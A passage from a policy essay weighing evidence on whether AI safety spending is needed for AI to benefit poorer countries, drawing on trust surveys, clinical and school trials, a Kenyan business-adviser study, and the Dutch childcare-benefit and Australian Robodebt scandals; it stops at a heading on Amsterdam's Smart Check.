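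The largest study is by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies 57% were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Yet Microsoft's estimates show that people in the Global North use AI far more, so distrust cannot explain the gap in use. Price, electricity, connectivity and language are more likely explanations.

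Wiaterek and colleagues grant that trust is already high across Global Majority communities, and they attribute it to AI's "tangible developmental benefits". That reverses their own argument, because it means that people found the technology useful first and came to trust it afterwards.

The survey reached people online, who in poor countries are more urban and better educated than average. A patient at a rural clinic who has never used a chatbot may be warier than the typical respondent. Even within the sample, 43% of people in emerging economies did not say they were willing to trust AI, and some of them may avoid it for that reason. Seven in ten respondents worldwide thought AI needed regulation, but people can want regulation and still use AI without it.

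Trust can also fall after a failure. Vergara Cobos and colleagues cite studies in which cyber incidents made people trust digital services less and use them less. Vergara Cobos reports that companies hit by an attack can lose sales for up to three years, although over 90% of this literature covers only the United States. A country where people trust AI has more to lose from a scandal, so safety spending there protects adoption that has already happened. This is a weaker claim than saying that adoption cannot begin without such spending.

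High trust can also cause harm, because someone who trusts a chatbot too readily will follow it when it gets a dose wrong. This resembles the outcome in Bashir and colleagues' model where unsafe products stay popular because they are still better than nothing. Safety spending is then valuable because it reduces harm among people who would have used the system anyway. Wiaterek and Perlo's case would be stronger if it rested on this reduction in harm rather than on adoption.

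### Whether certification raises trust

Safety can persuade people to use an AI system only if they have some way to tell that the system is safe. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues tested a label showing that an auditor had approved the system. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about AI systems in low-stakes and high-stakes situations, with and without the label. The label raised both trust and willingness to use the AI, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy but would do less for worries about how well the system worked.

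This supports the premise that visible assurance increases trust, at least a little. But the participants lived in a rich country and reported only what they would do, and stated intentions are easier to change than behavior. The result also doesn't show that trust depends on safety itself. People reassured by a label cannot check the audit behind it, so a careless audit might reassure them just as well. Carpenter and colleagues' model of approval avoids this problem only because buyers in it can see real test results.

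A label also has to make sense to the person reading it. In their review of research on security labels, Vergara Cobos and colleagues note that a label's success depends on whether consumers understand it, whether governments help pay for it and whether its design suits the setting. A certificate in English on a start-up screen would mean little to the nurse's patients. They are more likely to rely on the nurse, so the nurse is the one who has to find the certificate convincing. Researchers could settle the matter by putting a label on a real chatbot in some clinics, leaving it off in others, and counting who uses it.

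### Whether investors reward safety

Wiaterek and colleagues write that clear and stable regulation signals "predictability and safety" and so attracts investment. They offer no figures for this, and they conflate predictability with safety. A permissive law that never changes is more predictable than a strict one that the government keeps revising. Investors who want predictability therefore have reason to favour clear rules, but not necessarily demanding ones.

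There is some evidence that investors punish companies for bad security, and punish them more for hiding attacks. Vergara Cobos describes a study of American companies whose shares lost 0.72% over a month when they promptly disclosed a cyberattack. When outsiders discovered an attack the company had hidden, the loss was 3.56%. This is a reason to require disclosure, but the study concerns listed companies in the world's deepest capital market. It is weak evidence about whether a fund will invest in a data centre in Kampala.

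Some people in the industry doubt that safety has much influence on business decisions. Amir Banifatemi, chief responsible AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, told a meeting in New Delhi that companies leave safety out of their financial planning. "There is no penalty of not being safe," he said, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026).

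Of the five premises, the one about investors has the least evidence behind it. Kenya has done more on AI safety than other African states, and in 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion digital programme there. But Kenya's large technology sector and nearly two million digital workers could account for both, so the case does not show that safety work attracted the investment.

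### Who can test what they import

The claim about capacity has stronger evidence. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) used the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 138 countries, to assess African states' work on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI. Only 11 of the 41 African countries in the index showed any concrete activity, which is the source of the widely quoted 26.8%. Africa had the lowest average score of any region in this area. Wiaterek and Adan are among the paper's two dozen authors, so it is not independent support for their argument, but the count comes from the index.

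The index counted a country as having "activity" if there was evidence of just one government policy, one government action or one initiative by a university or charity. Only Kenya had all three, and part of its evidence was a digital master plan that called for a future AI strategy to deal with safety. The index may have missed some activity, because the researchers recorded what they could find and a ministry may test software without publishing anything about it. The index also dates from 2024, before several recent initiatives.

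Safety testing requires computing equipment as well as policy. Segun and colleagues cite figures that put Africa's share of the world's supercomputers below 1%, and they argue that this keeps African groups from running the large automated evaluations central to the work of AI safety institutes. These institutes are public bodies, first set up in Britain and the United States, that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. No African country had one when Segun and colleagues wrote.

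Kenya belongs to the institutes' international network, which was launched in the United States in November 2024. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said in February 2026 that his country was the network's only member from the Global South. Orembo, who sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, wrote in July that very few countries from the Global South took part. She argues that countries outside the network miss the chance to test foreign systems and must rely on evidence from other places, even though a system that is safe where its makers tested it may be unsafe elsewhere.

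Membership doesn't solve the problem by itself. The institutes get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with the companies, and a small country has little power to demand one. Richer countries also depend on foreign developers, and most of Europe imports its frontier models. "The global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies," Thigo said, according to Digital Watch's transcript. But a poorer country lacks both the means to find out how an imported system behaves among its own people and a market large enough to make the developer fix the problems it finds.

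Research groups in poorer countries have begun to pool their efforts. On 20 February 2026, at the New Delhi summit, they launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance and ITS Rio in Brazil. Digital Watch lists five projects for the first year:

- tests of how well models work in many languages
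- a classification of harms to women, for use in a database of incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI
- methods of evaluation, starting with effects on labour markets
- an assessment of whether AI health tools help doctors

These are plans, and the network's members are civil society and research organisations that cannot keep a product off the market. They did get some help at the summit, where leading AI companies promised to share data on how people use their models and to develop multilingual tests, according to Abhishek Singh of India's government AI programme.

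### Whether the tests look for the right harms

More safety institutes would not necessarily make AI safer for the nurse's patients. Orembo distinguishes the risks of a model, such as its ability to deceive people or help make a biological weapon, from the risks of deployment, which depend on who uses the model and where. Safety institutes concentrate on the risks of models, so a model can pass all their tests and still cause harm when it is deployed. The harms she sees in Africa mostly come from deployment: a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers, a welfare system with no appeal, and a medical translator that fails in a language nobody tested.

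At the New Delhi launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from maternity care. In some local languages, the phrase for "her waters have broken" translates literally as "thrown away water", and a system that reads it that way could miss an emergency. A speaker of the language could find this error in an afternoon, but it would not show up in tests for bioweapons risks.

Orembo also points out that many safety measures depend on working courts, data protection authorities and an active press. In a rich country, a company that has to publish a report on its model's failures may face lawsuits or bad publicity. Where nobody has the means to read the report or act on it, publishing it achieves little. Copying another country's safety requirements without such institutions may therefore impose the same burdens while bringing few of the benefits.

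This is a serious objection to the existing institutes, but a weaker one to Wiaterek and Perlo, who already accept much of it. They advise poorer countries to measure what matters locally, such as AI's effects on informal work and the safety of models in local languages, rather than repeat existing safety research. And Orembo calls the concerns about frontier models legitimate. Those dangers, such as a pandemic or an AI-assisted attack on a bank, would reach poorer countries however little AI they use, and most of these countries can do little about the models themselves. They therefore have reason to want the existing institutes to succeed while spending their own money on tests that nobody else will run.

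The broader definition of safety makes the argument less useful. Segun and colleagues include job losses, electronic waste and the water that data centres consume among the risks of AI safety. At the New Delhi meeting, Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, suggested that a farming tool with a male voice might provoke violence against women in some households. Each of these may deserve study, but once "safety" covers every harm that AI could do, the claim that AI brings no benefit without safety comes close to meaning that AI does no good when it does too much harm, which nobody disputes. The claim also doesn't help a health ministry decide which test to pay for first.

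No single country can run all of these tests. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and Masakhane works on about 50 of them. Natasha Crampton, who oversees responsible AI at Microsoft, asked how careful evaluation with local communities could extend to thousands of languages, and noted that it has to continue as the models change. Orembo proposes one institute under the African Union instead of 54 national ones, which would make it easier for countries with a common language, such as Hausa or Swahili, to share a test. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras warned that several such networks were starting at once and might compete.

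A good test helps only if somebody acts on the results. Urvashi Aneja, founder of Digital Futures Lab, sees government purchasing as the way to make that happen. A ministry that buys a chatbot for every clinic in the country can write a local-language test into the contract and refuse to pay until the product passes. The ministry can do this without a supercomputer or a seat in the institutes' network, but it needs a supplier that wants the contract enough to fix the product.

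## Trials of AI in clinics, schools and small firms

Field trials are the best guide for a ministry deciding what a test in a contract should measure, because they record what happens to patients, pupils and businesses once people use a tool. They can also help settle whether the benefit depends on safeguards, supervision and careful introduction, or whether access alone is enough, but most trials only compare AI with no AI. Such a trial may find that pupils with a closely supervised chatbot learn more than pupils without one, but an unsupervised chatbot might have helped them just as much. To find out, researchers have to give several groups the same AI with different safeguards, and few have done so.

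Few good trials have tested AI in medicine. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) cites a review that found 4,609 studies of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in clinical medicine. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 were randomised trials that followed patients forward in time. Most clinical evaluations of these models use English-language data from Western health care.

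### An AI adviser in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since superseded. The tool checks the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red light. The officer has to read a red warning before continuing but may then ignore it.

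Penda had tried an earlier version in 2024. Its staff audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could judge. That's reassuring, but an audit of this size could miss a fault that affects 2% or 3% of cases.

Penda then gave the new version to half its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. A panel of 108 doctors graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing who had used the tool. Over the main seven weeks, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

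In the first month, clinicians with the tool had some training but left red warnings unresolved almost as often as colleagues who couldn't see them. Penda responded by appointing a champion in each clinic, coaching individuals and showing clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at about 40% among the others. Most of the reductions in error also became larger.

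| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction after active support began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues treat the difference as evidence for active support. They may well be right, but Penda also changed the tool during that first month. Its engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and staff adjusted the warnings so that they no longer called for tests the clinics didn't offer. Clinicians had also had a month's practice. The estimates are imprecise too. The reduction in treatment errors could be anywhere from −3% to 11% in the first month, and from 7% to 18% later. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote it.

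The evidence is inconclusive on whether fewer errors in the notes lead to healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 103 of Penda's clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. For example, one clinic contributed 329 patients with AI and 24 without.

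Reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate when officers had the tool, and they attributed no serious harm to the AI. Several things could explain why patients did not clearly benefit. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so there are few failures even in a trial of this size. Penda's standards were also already high. An older system of automatic reminders, which used no language model, had helped raise compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. This time the researchers also added no incentives to use the tool, so officers may have paid less attention to it than they did when they had active support.

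A trial can also miss rare but important benefits. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping to catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. One such case proves little, but if the tool helps catch a few in every ten thousand visits, this trial would not have detected the benefit.

Human supervision in the trial blocked many useful answers, as a safeguard classifier does on a strict setting. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers disregarded 232 of the 1,000. Even if these included all 42 bad ones, officers also rejected at least 190 that the panel had not judged unsafe or inappropriate. The panel considered 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

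Neither Nairobi study varied the safeguard. Every officer with the tool received the same warnings and made the final decision, so the studies don't show how patients would have fared if they had consulted the AI directly. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026), a Nigerian evaluation, comes closer to testing the value of safety work. It compared a small model from Meta with a version that the researchers had trained on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health. The trained version scored only 4.9% better overall, but it had half as many critical issues, and clinicians preferred it in 78% of cases.

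An average quality score can therefore hide most of the safety gain, which matters for a ministry deciding what to require in a contract. But the study compared written answers and did not test the models with mothers, and the researchers work for HelpMum, which made the trained version. The base model was also small and old by 2026 standards, so a newer one might have had fewer critical issues to remove.

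### Guardrails for pupils

Schools have produced more direct tests. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group used an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced, another used a tutor version of the same model, and a third had only textbooks and notes. The tutor version included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

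Pupils with the plain version solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils with only books, but then did 17% worse on a test without AI. Pupils with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as the book group, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

This is the clearest case in which researchers varied the safeguard, and people often overstate the result. The guardrails prevented harm but produced no gain on the test. In the model of net benefit, h fell and v stayed near zero. The experiment supports the claim that access without safeguards can leave pupils worse off, but not the claim that adding safeguards makes access worthwhile. A school could also easily misjudge these tools, because a headteacher who looked only at practice scores would have considered both versions a great success.

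A much larger study suggests that the harm extends beyond one school and four lessons. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese pupils for 30 months as they took up AI at different times, apparently without guidance from their schools. Homework scores rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months. Scores on the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss took about two years to appear. The study did not randomise AI use, so pupils whose grades were about to fall for other reasons may have adopted it sooner.

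The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of users who finished their homework unusually fast and scored unusually well, which suggests that AI was doing the work for them. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

Simply having access to AI can also help students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at an American college up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Half could use ChatGPT however they liked. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students with ChatGPT scored 0.28 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). The median effect across 747 education trials that Contractor and Reyes cite was 0.10. A week later the gain was 0.21, though that estimate is less certain. Some students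 broke the rules and used outside help on the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the immediate gain.

This result conflicts with the strict claim that safety is a precondition for benefit, because the students had only the safeguards that OpenAI had already built in. But the laboratory provided some supervision, since students couldn't use AI to finish early and leave, and they knew a test was coming. Of those who used AI, 61% used it only to help them work, mostly by explaining concepts, and 9% used it only to do the work for them. The proportions seem to have been nearly reversed in China, where pupils used AI at home.

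Contractor and Reyes also collected six experiments in which researchers gave learners the same AI tool and randomly varied how they steered people to use it. Steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations in four of them, including the Turkish one, but did not in the other two. One of those two, Franco, Irmert and Isaksson's *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (2026), was a laboratory experiment with 572 people. Written guidance led participants to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not improve their exam scores. Written guidance did raise scores in another of the six experiments, so the type of steering doesn't explain the difference. These experiments suggest that guidance helps, though not reliably.

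### Lessons with a teacher in the room

The trials from poorer countries are more encouraging, but they provide less evidence about safeguards. The World Bank ran a six-week after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria, in mid-2024 for first-year senior secondary pupils. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve 90-minute English sessions in which pairs of pupils shared a computer and used Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot then based on GPT-4. Teachers had three days of training, which covered the chatbot's tendency to invent facts. They began each session with a prepared prompt that told the AI to act as a tutor, then walked around the room to keep pupils on task.

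The programme raised English scores by 0.23 standard deviations. It raised scores on the whole assessment, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, by 0.31 standard deviations. Pupils also did better on their regular end-of-year English exam. The World Bank's reviewers, San Martin and Sajid (2025), reran the analysis and reproduced every result.

Still, it's hard to tell what caused the gain. De Simone and colleagues chose participants by lottery from the 52% of pupils who had volunteered, and those who lost the lottery just carried on with school. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of a chatbot, up to 18 extra hours of English, a computer, a partner and a trained teacher. Some of the gain might have come from the extra hours of English, even without AI.

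A trial in Sierra Leone avoids much of this problem and is the better guide. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms in Port Loko District. For eight weeks, half the classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half their mathematics lessons. The AI replaced ordinary teaching time instead of adding to it, and teachers in both groups received the same one-day training. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 3.0 Pro, which were also newer than the models used in Nigeria.

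Pupils in the AI classrooms gained 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. The plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. The AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record trials, lists 1,423 pupils in the final balanced panel, so about a fifth of the original pupils are missing. Google ran the trial of its own product but hired an outside company to set the tests.

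Guided Learning asks questions and seldom gives solutions, much like the tutor version in Turkey. Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2.1% of its messages, and pupils mainly sought answers in 5% of conversations. Google and Fab AI write that the programme "is not a technological fix" and credit the teachers, who planned the lessons and led the discussions. They may be right, but the trial can't show that either the teachers' guidance or Guided Learning was necessary, because every classroom that used Gemini had both.

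Some evidence suggests that pupils in poorer countries can benefit with less supervision. De Simone and colleagues cite a trial in Ghana in which pupils used an AI mathematics tutor on a phone, on their own, for an hour a week. They gained 0.36 standard deviations more than pupils without it. However, the tutor was purpose-built, not a general chatbot.

Supervisors can misuse AI too. FutureEd describes a June 2026 draft paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, about an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of Turkish private schools. One of the researchers, Sungu, suspects that teachers let AI produce lesson plans and homework with little input, and that the results were not good enough. Putting a teacher in charge is therefore a safeguard only if the teacher stays involved.

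### A business adviser that helped some firms and hurt others

Results differed in small firms, because their owners had no teacher or clinical guideline to rely on. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave a randomly chosen group among 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to an AI business adviser based on GPT-4. After five months, access had no detectable average effect on revenue or profit.

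The average combines opposite results. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that businesses that were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the AI, while stronger ones may have done over 15% better. Owners in both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which advice they chose to follow.

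Ordinary safety tests would have missed this, because an examiner reading the adviser's answers one at a time would have found nothing obviously harmful. The harm came from a struggling owner acting on the wrong suggestion. A human mentor might have prevented it, or the AI could have asked about the firm's finances before recommending anything. Otis and colleagues tested neither, so the trial shows that access alone was not enough for the weaker firms, but it doesn't show what would have been enough.

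The schools in Nigeria and Sierra Leone had a milder version of the same problem. In both countries, pupils who started with better results gained more. In Sierra Leone, the estimates imply that a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06, compared with about 0.45 for a pupil one standard deviation above. Nobody appears to have been harmed, but the tool helped the pupils who needed most help the least. Google and Fab AI acknowledge this and don't expect better models alone to fix it.

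This complicates the claim that access reduces inequality. Offering the business adviser only to successful firms would have produced a better average result than offering it to everyone, but it would have excluded the owners such programmes usually exist to help. If safety work can make the tool useful to those owners, it widens access by letting more users benefit, even if the number of users stays the same.

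### Whether safety or good design made the difference

These tools may instead have succeeded because people designed them well, with safety contributing little.

Penda's experience fits this explanation. Its changes in the first month were mostly about speed and convenience. In earlier testing, the tool had shown red warnings about missing parts of a patient's history so often that Penda chose a more lenient threshold to keep clinicians from ignoring all the warnings. A rule that required the tool to flag every omission might have made patients less safe.

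The Turkish guardrails are harder to classify because the tutor version withheld answers, which is a restriction, and also drew on material from teachers, which is better content. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two. A follow-up could give one group the hints without the teachers' material and another group the material without the restriction.

More recent trials suggest that results depend heavily on the structure around the AI. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 American middle schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor set to coach pupils instead of giving answers. Pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what they would have gained from practising on the Khan Academy website, which Khanmigo is part of. Withholding answers was not enough to produce large gains. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found the most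 promising results when the AI was part of a system that made pupils master each step, though these were only marginally significant.

Newer models may also need less structure. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human ones on material for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found that students learned about as much from each. Each AI tutor ran on only two prompts, one for planning lessons and one for teaching. If that holds for younger pupils in poorer countries, a programme like the Nigerian one may now need less preparation. But those prompts still instructed the model to teach, and most of the Chinese pupils apparently didn't ask their chatbots to do that, though they could have.

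A tutoring prompt counts as a safety investment in the broad sense, because it makes AI less likely to harm learning, but it has little in common with what AI companies and safety institutes usually test for. The models used in every group of these trials already had their developers' safety training, so the trials measure only the effect of what people added afterwards, not the value of that training.

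The trials give a health or education ministry more reason to spend on training, supervision and local testing than to adopt any particular safety requirement. A certificate that a model refuses dangerous requests, for example, would not have helped the Turkish school predict whether its pupils would learn.

### What delay costs

If a tool works, people go without its benefits for as long as it is delayed. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent about 22,000 diagnostic errors and 29,000 treatment errors a year across Penda's 400,000 visits, so each month of delay would mean roughly 2,400 more treatment errors. Agweyu and colleagues put the cost of running the model at $0.04 per patient, less than the $0.15 that officers with the tool saved on antibiotics, though neither figure includes staff time or software development.

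The later trial's estimate is more useful because an error in the notes often does no lasting harm. The estimate is five fewer treatment failures per thousand patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Across all of Penda's visits, that would be 2,000 fewer failures a year, so each month of delay would mean about 170 more failures, but the true reduction could be zero.

This makes it possible to estimate roughly whether a safety check would prevent more failures than it causes. Suppose Penda delayed the tool by a month for an audit, and 170 avoidable failures occurred as a result. If the audit uncovered a fault that would otherwise cause one extra failure per thousand visits, fixing it would prevent about 33 failures a month and make up for the delay in about five months. If there were only a one-in-five chance of finding such a fault, making up for the delay would take about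 two years on average. A short audit of a tool that will be used for years is therefore easy to justify, but repeated audits that seldom find anything are not.

Penda also tested AI Consult without making everyone wait for it. Half its clinicians used the tool, while for the other half it ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have shown. A clinic could use the same silent mode to check a new tool's advice before any patient depends on it.

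The estimates for schools look much larger. De Simone and colleagues equate the gains from six weeks in Nigeria with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, and Google and Fab AI equate theirs with 1.2 to 1.7 years. These conversions mostly reflect how little pupils in these countries learn in an ordinary year, around 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations judging by these figures. Neither trial shows whether the gains last. De Simone and colleagues also project that a full year of the programme would add 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, which assumes that pupils keep gaining at the same rate. The much smaller yearly gains from Khanmigo are a reason to doubt that assumption, although they come from American schools.

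Delaying access to AI can also protect people. Weaker Kenyan firms would have been better off without the AI business adviser, and most of the Chinese pupils who used AI would probably have done better in their exams if they had started later or not at all.

The measures that accompanied the successful programmes also took little time. Teachers trained for three days in Nigeria and for five or six hours in Sierra Leone. A school system loses almost nothing by delaying an AI tutor for a week to train its teachers, but if it waits two years for a certificate, many pupils will have left school before they can use the tutor.

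## Automated decisions in public services

People who live on public benefits cannot opt out when a government uses software to pick whom to investigate or to work out what they owe, whereas a pupil can close a chatbot and a clinical officer can ignore a red warning. In Bashir and colleagues' model, users can punish an unsafe product by abandoning it. When a welfare agency is the user, claimants bear most of the harm, so the agency may have little reason to stop until a court, a newspaper or a parliament forces it to.

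The Netherlands and Australia have two of the best-documented failures. Neither involved a chatbot or anything else that resembles today's frontier models.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a model that scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model adjusted itself as it processed cases and treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. The authorities suspended benefits for the parents the model selected and investigated them. The officials handling a case could not see what had produced the score.

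The rules around the model caused much of the harm. Parents who had left a signature off a childcare contract might have to repay large sums at once. The authorities also had to seize enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of looking for them, so they had a reason to press even incorrect claims. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. Without the nationality factor, the model would still have exposed parents to these rules, though probably a different mix of parents.

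The cabinet fell over the affair in 2021. According to the government's answers to parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), by the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and spent about €6.9 billion of an €11.3 billion budget on redress. That is roughly €158,000 per recognised parent, although the basic compensation averages about €40,400. Judges have ordered the recovery agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a deadline, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

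The number of victims is uncertain. A quick first screening rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims. In 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not due. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) rejects this, arguing that records of which letters the tax office sent can't show what happened to a family. The ministry sees reassessing everyone as the only way to settle the matter, but refuses to do so. The figure of 43,753 counts the people the state recognises as victims of the whole scandal, not those the model selected.

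### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a flawed method to calculate welfare debts. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the system averaged income data from the tax office and assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and claims benefits in the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, the student appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, and receives a demand for a debt that doesn't exist.

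The Independent reports that Australia's Robodebt scheme affected more than 440,000 people, many of them among the country's poorest, and was linked to multiple suicides. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million it had collected unlawfully, plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. The Independent puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, but A$1.76 billion of that is cancelled or refunded debt. The interest and the new compensation together come to about A$1,300 a person. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the first payments to people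 who choose an individual assessment are expected in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

### What carries over to newer AI

These cases are good evidence for the precondition position, at least for this kind of use. Robodebt had almost no safeguards, and the state later returned what it had taken and made further payments. In the model of net benefit, the harm per person exceeded the value.

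But the missing safeguards were ordinary ones. A legal opinion and a hand check of a few hundred debts would probably have exposed Robodebt's fault before it affected 440,000 people, and neither has much to do with AI safety research. The scandals therefore support spending on careful administration far more than spending on frontier risks.

Some of these problems would recur with any technology. Software repeats a mistake across a whole population before anyone wins an appeal. It also tempts agencies to make claimants prove their innocence, which is hard when nobody will tell them what the accusation is based on. Putting a person in charge of the final step may not help much. Dutch officials handled the cases that the childcare model selected, but the model gave them a score without reasons, so they had little to check.

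Newer AI could make errors harder to find. Robodebt made the same mistake in every case, so lawyers who understood one false debt could understand the rest. A language model that summarised claimants' files might get a date wrong in one and list a nonexistent partner in another. Each claimant would then have to prove a separate error.

### Different automation rather than less

The Dutch benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, stopped using the old model in July 2020. In *Ingebruikname van het selectiemodel IGB-Huur*, the responsible minister, Palmen-Schlangen (2025), told parliament that a new selection model for housing benefit would start on 1 June 2025. It looks for applicants who own the home they claim to rent and applicants who live with a partner or relative they left off the form. Both facts directly affect whether the person is entitled to the money. The agency ran two pilots first,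 and checked the model for bias, privacy risks and effects on human rights.

Dienst Toeslagen also says in its policy on algorithms that random samples are the foundation of its checks. This matters because an agency that investigates only people it already suspects will find errors only among them, and a model trained on the results will flag the same people. A random sample shows how common errors are among everyone else.

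Other Dutch agencies have made less progress. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 public service bodies about software that selects cases for scrutiny. Only 36 completed the questionnaire, so the results are no more than indicative, but the researchers also interviewed staff at eleven organisations. These organisations had generally not explicitly considered the risk of discrimination when they developed and managed their tools, and some were still working out which tools they had.

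In its reply, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties) calls such tools essential for organisations with very large caseloads, but admits that these organisations do not yet routinely test for bias. Five years after a scandal over automated selection brought down a government, Dutch agencies were still using it without the routine tests that the scandal had shown were clearly needed. Such tools may have to be safe to bring benefits, but agencies have not required safety before adopting them.

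### When a state cannot afford to make amends

Governments in poorer countries use automated assessment too. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) mentions low-income residents of India who were denied food subsidies by such systems. Wrongly losing a food ration harms a household immediately, because it has to find other food that week, while a person charged with a false debt can have some time to get a lawyer.

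The Dutch and Australian victims eventually got something back because journalists, lawyers and parliamentary or judicial inquiries pursued their cases for years, and because their governments could afford to pay billions once they lost. Few poorer states could spend anything close to €158,000 per victim. Orembo observes that civil society groups in Africa often come across such harms long before they appear in formal reporting systems. If so, paying those groups to take complaints, and continuing benefits while the agency investigates, may be one of the more useful safety investments.

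Manual systems also exclude people. Officials lose files, play favourites and misread forms, and an automated system that makes fewer mistakes would be an improvement even if its mistakes are shocking. To find out whether a system does make fewer, an agency has to measure how often its own staff get it wrong. Amsterdam did this, but other agencies may be reluctant to.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

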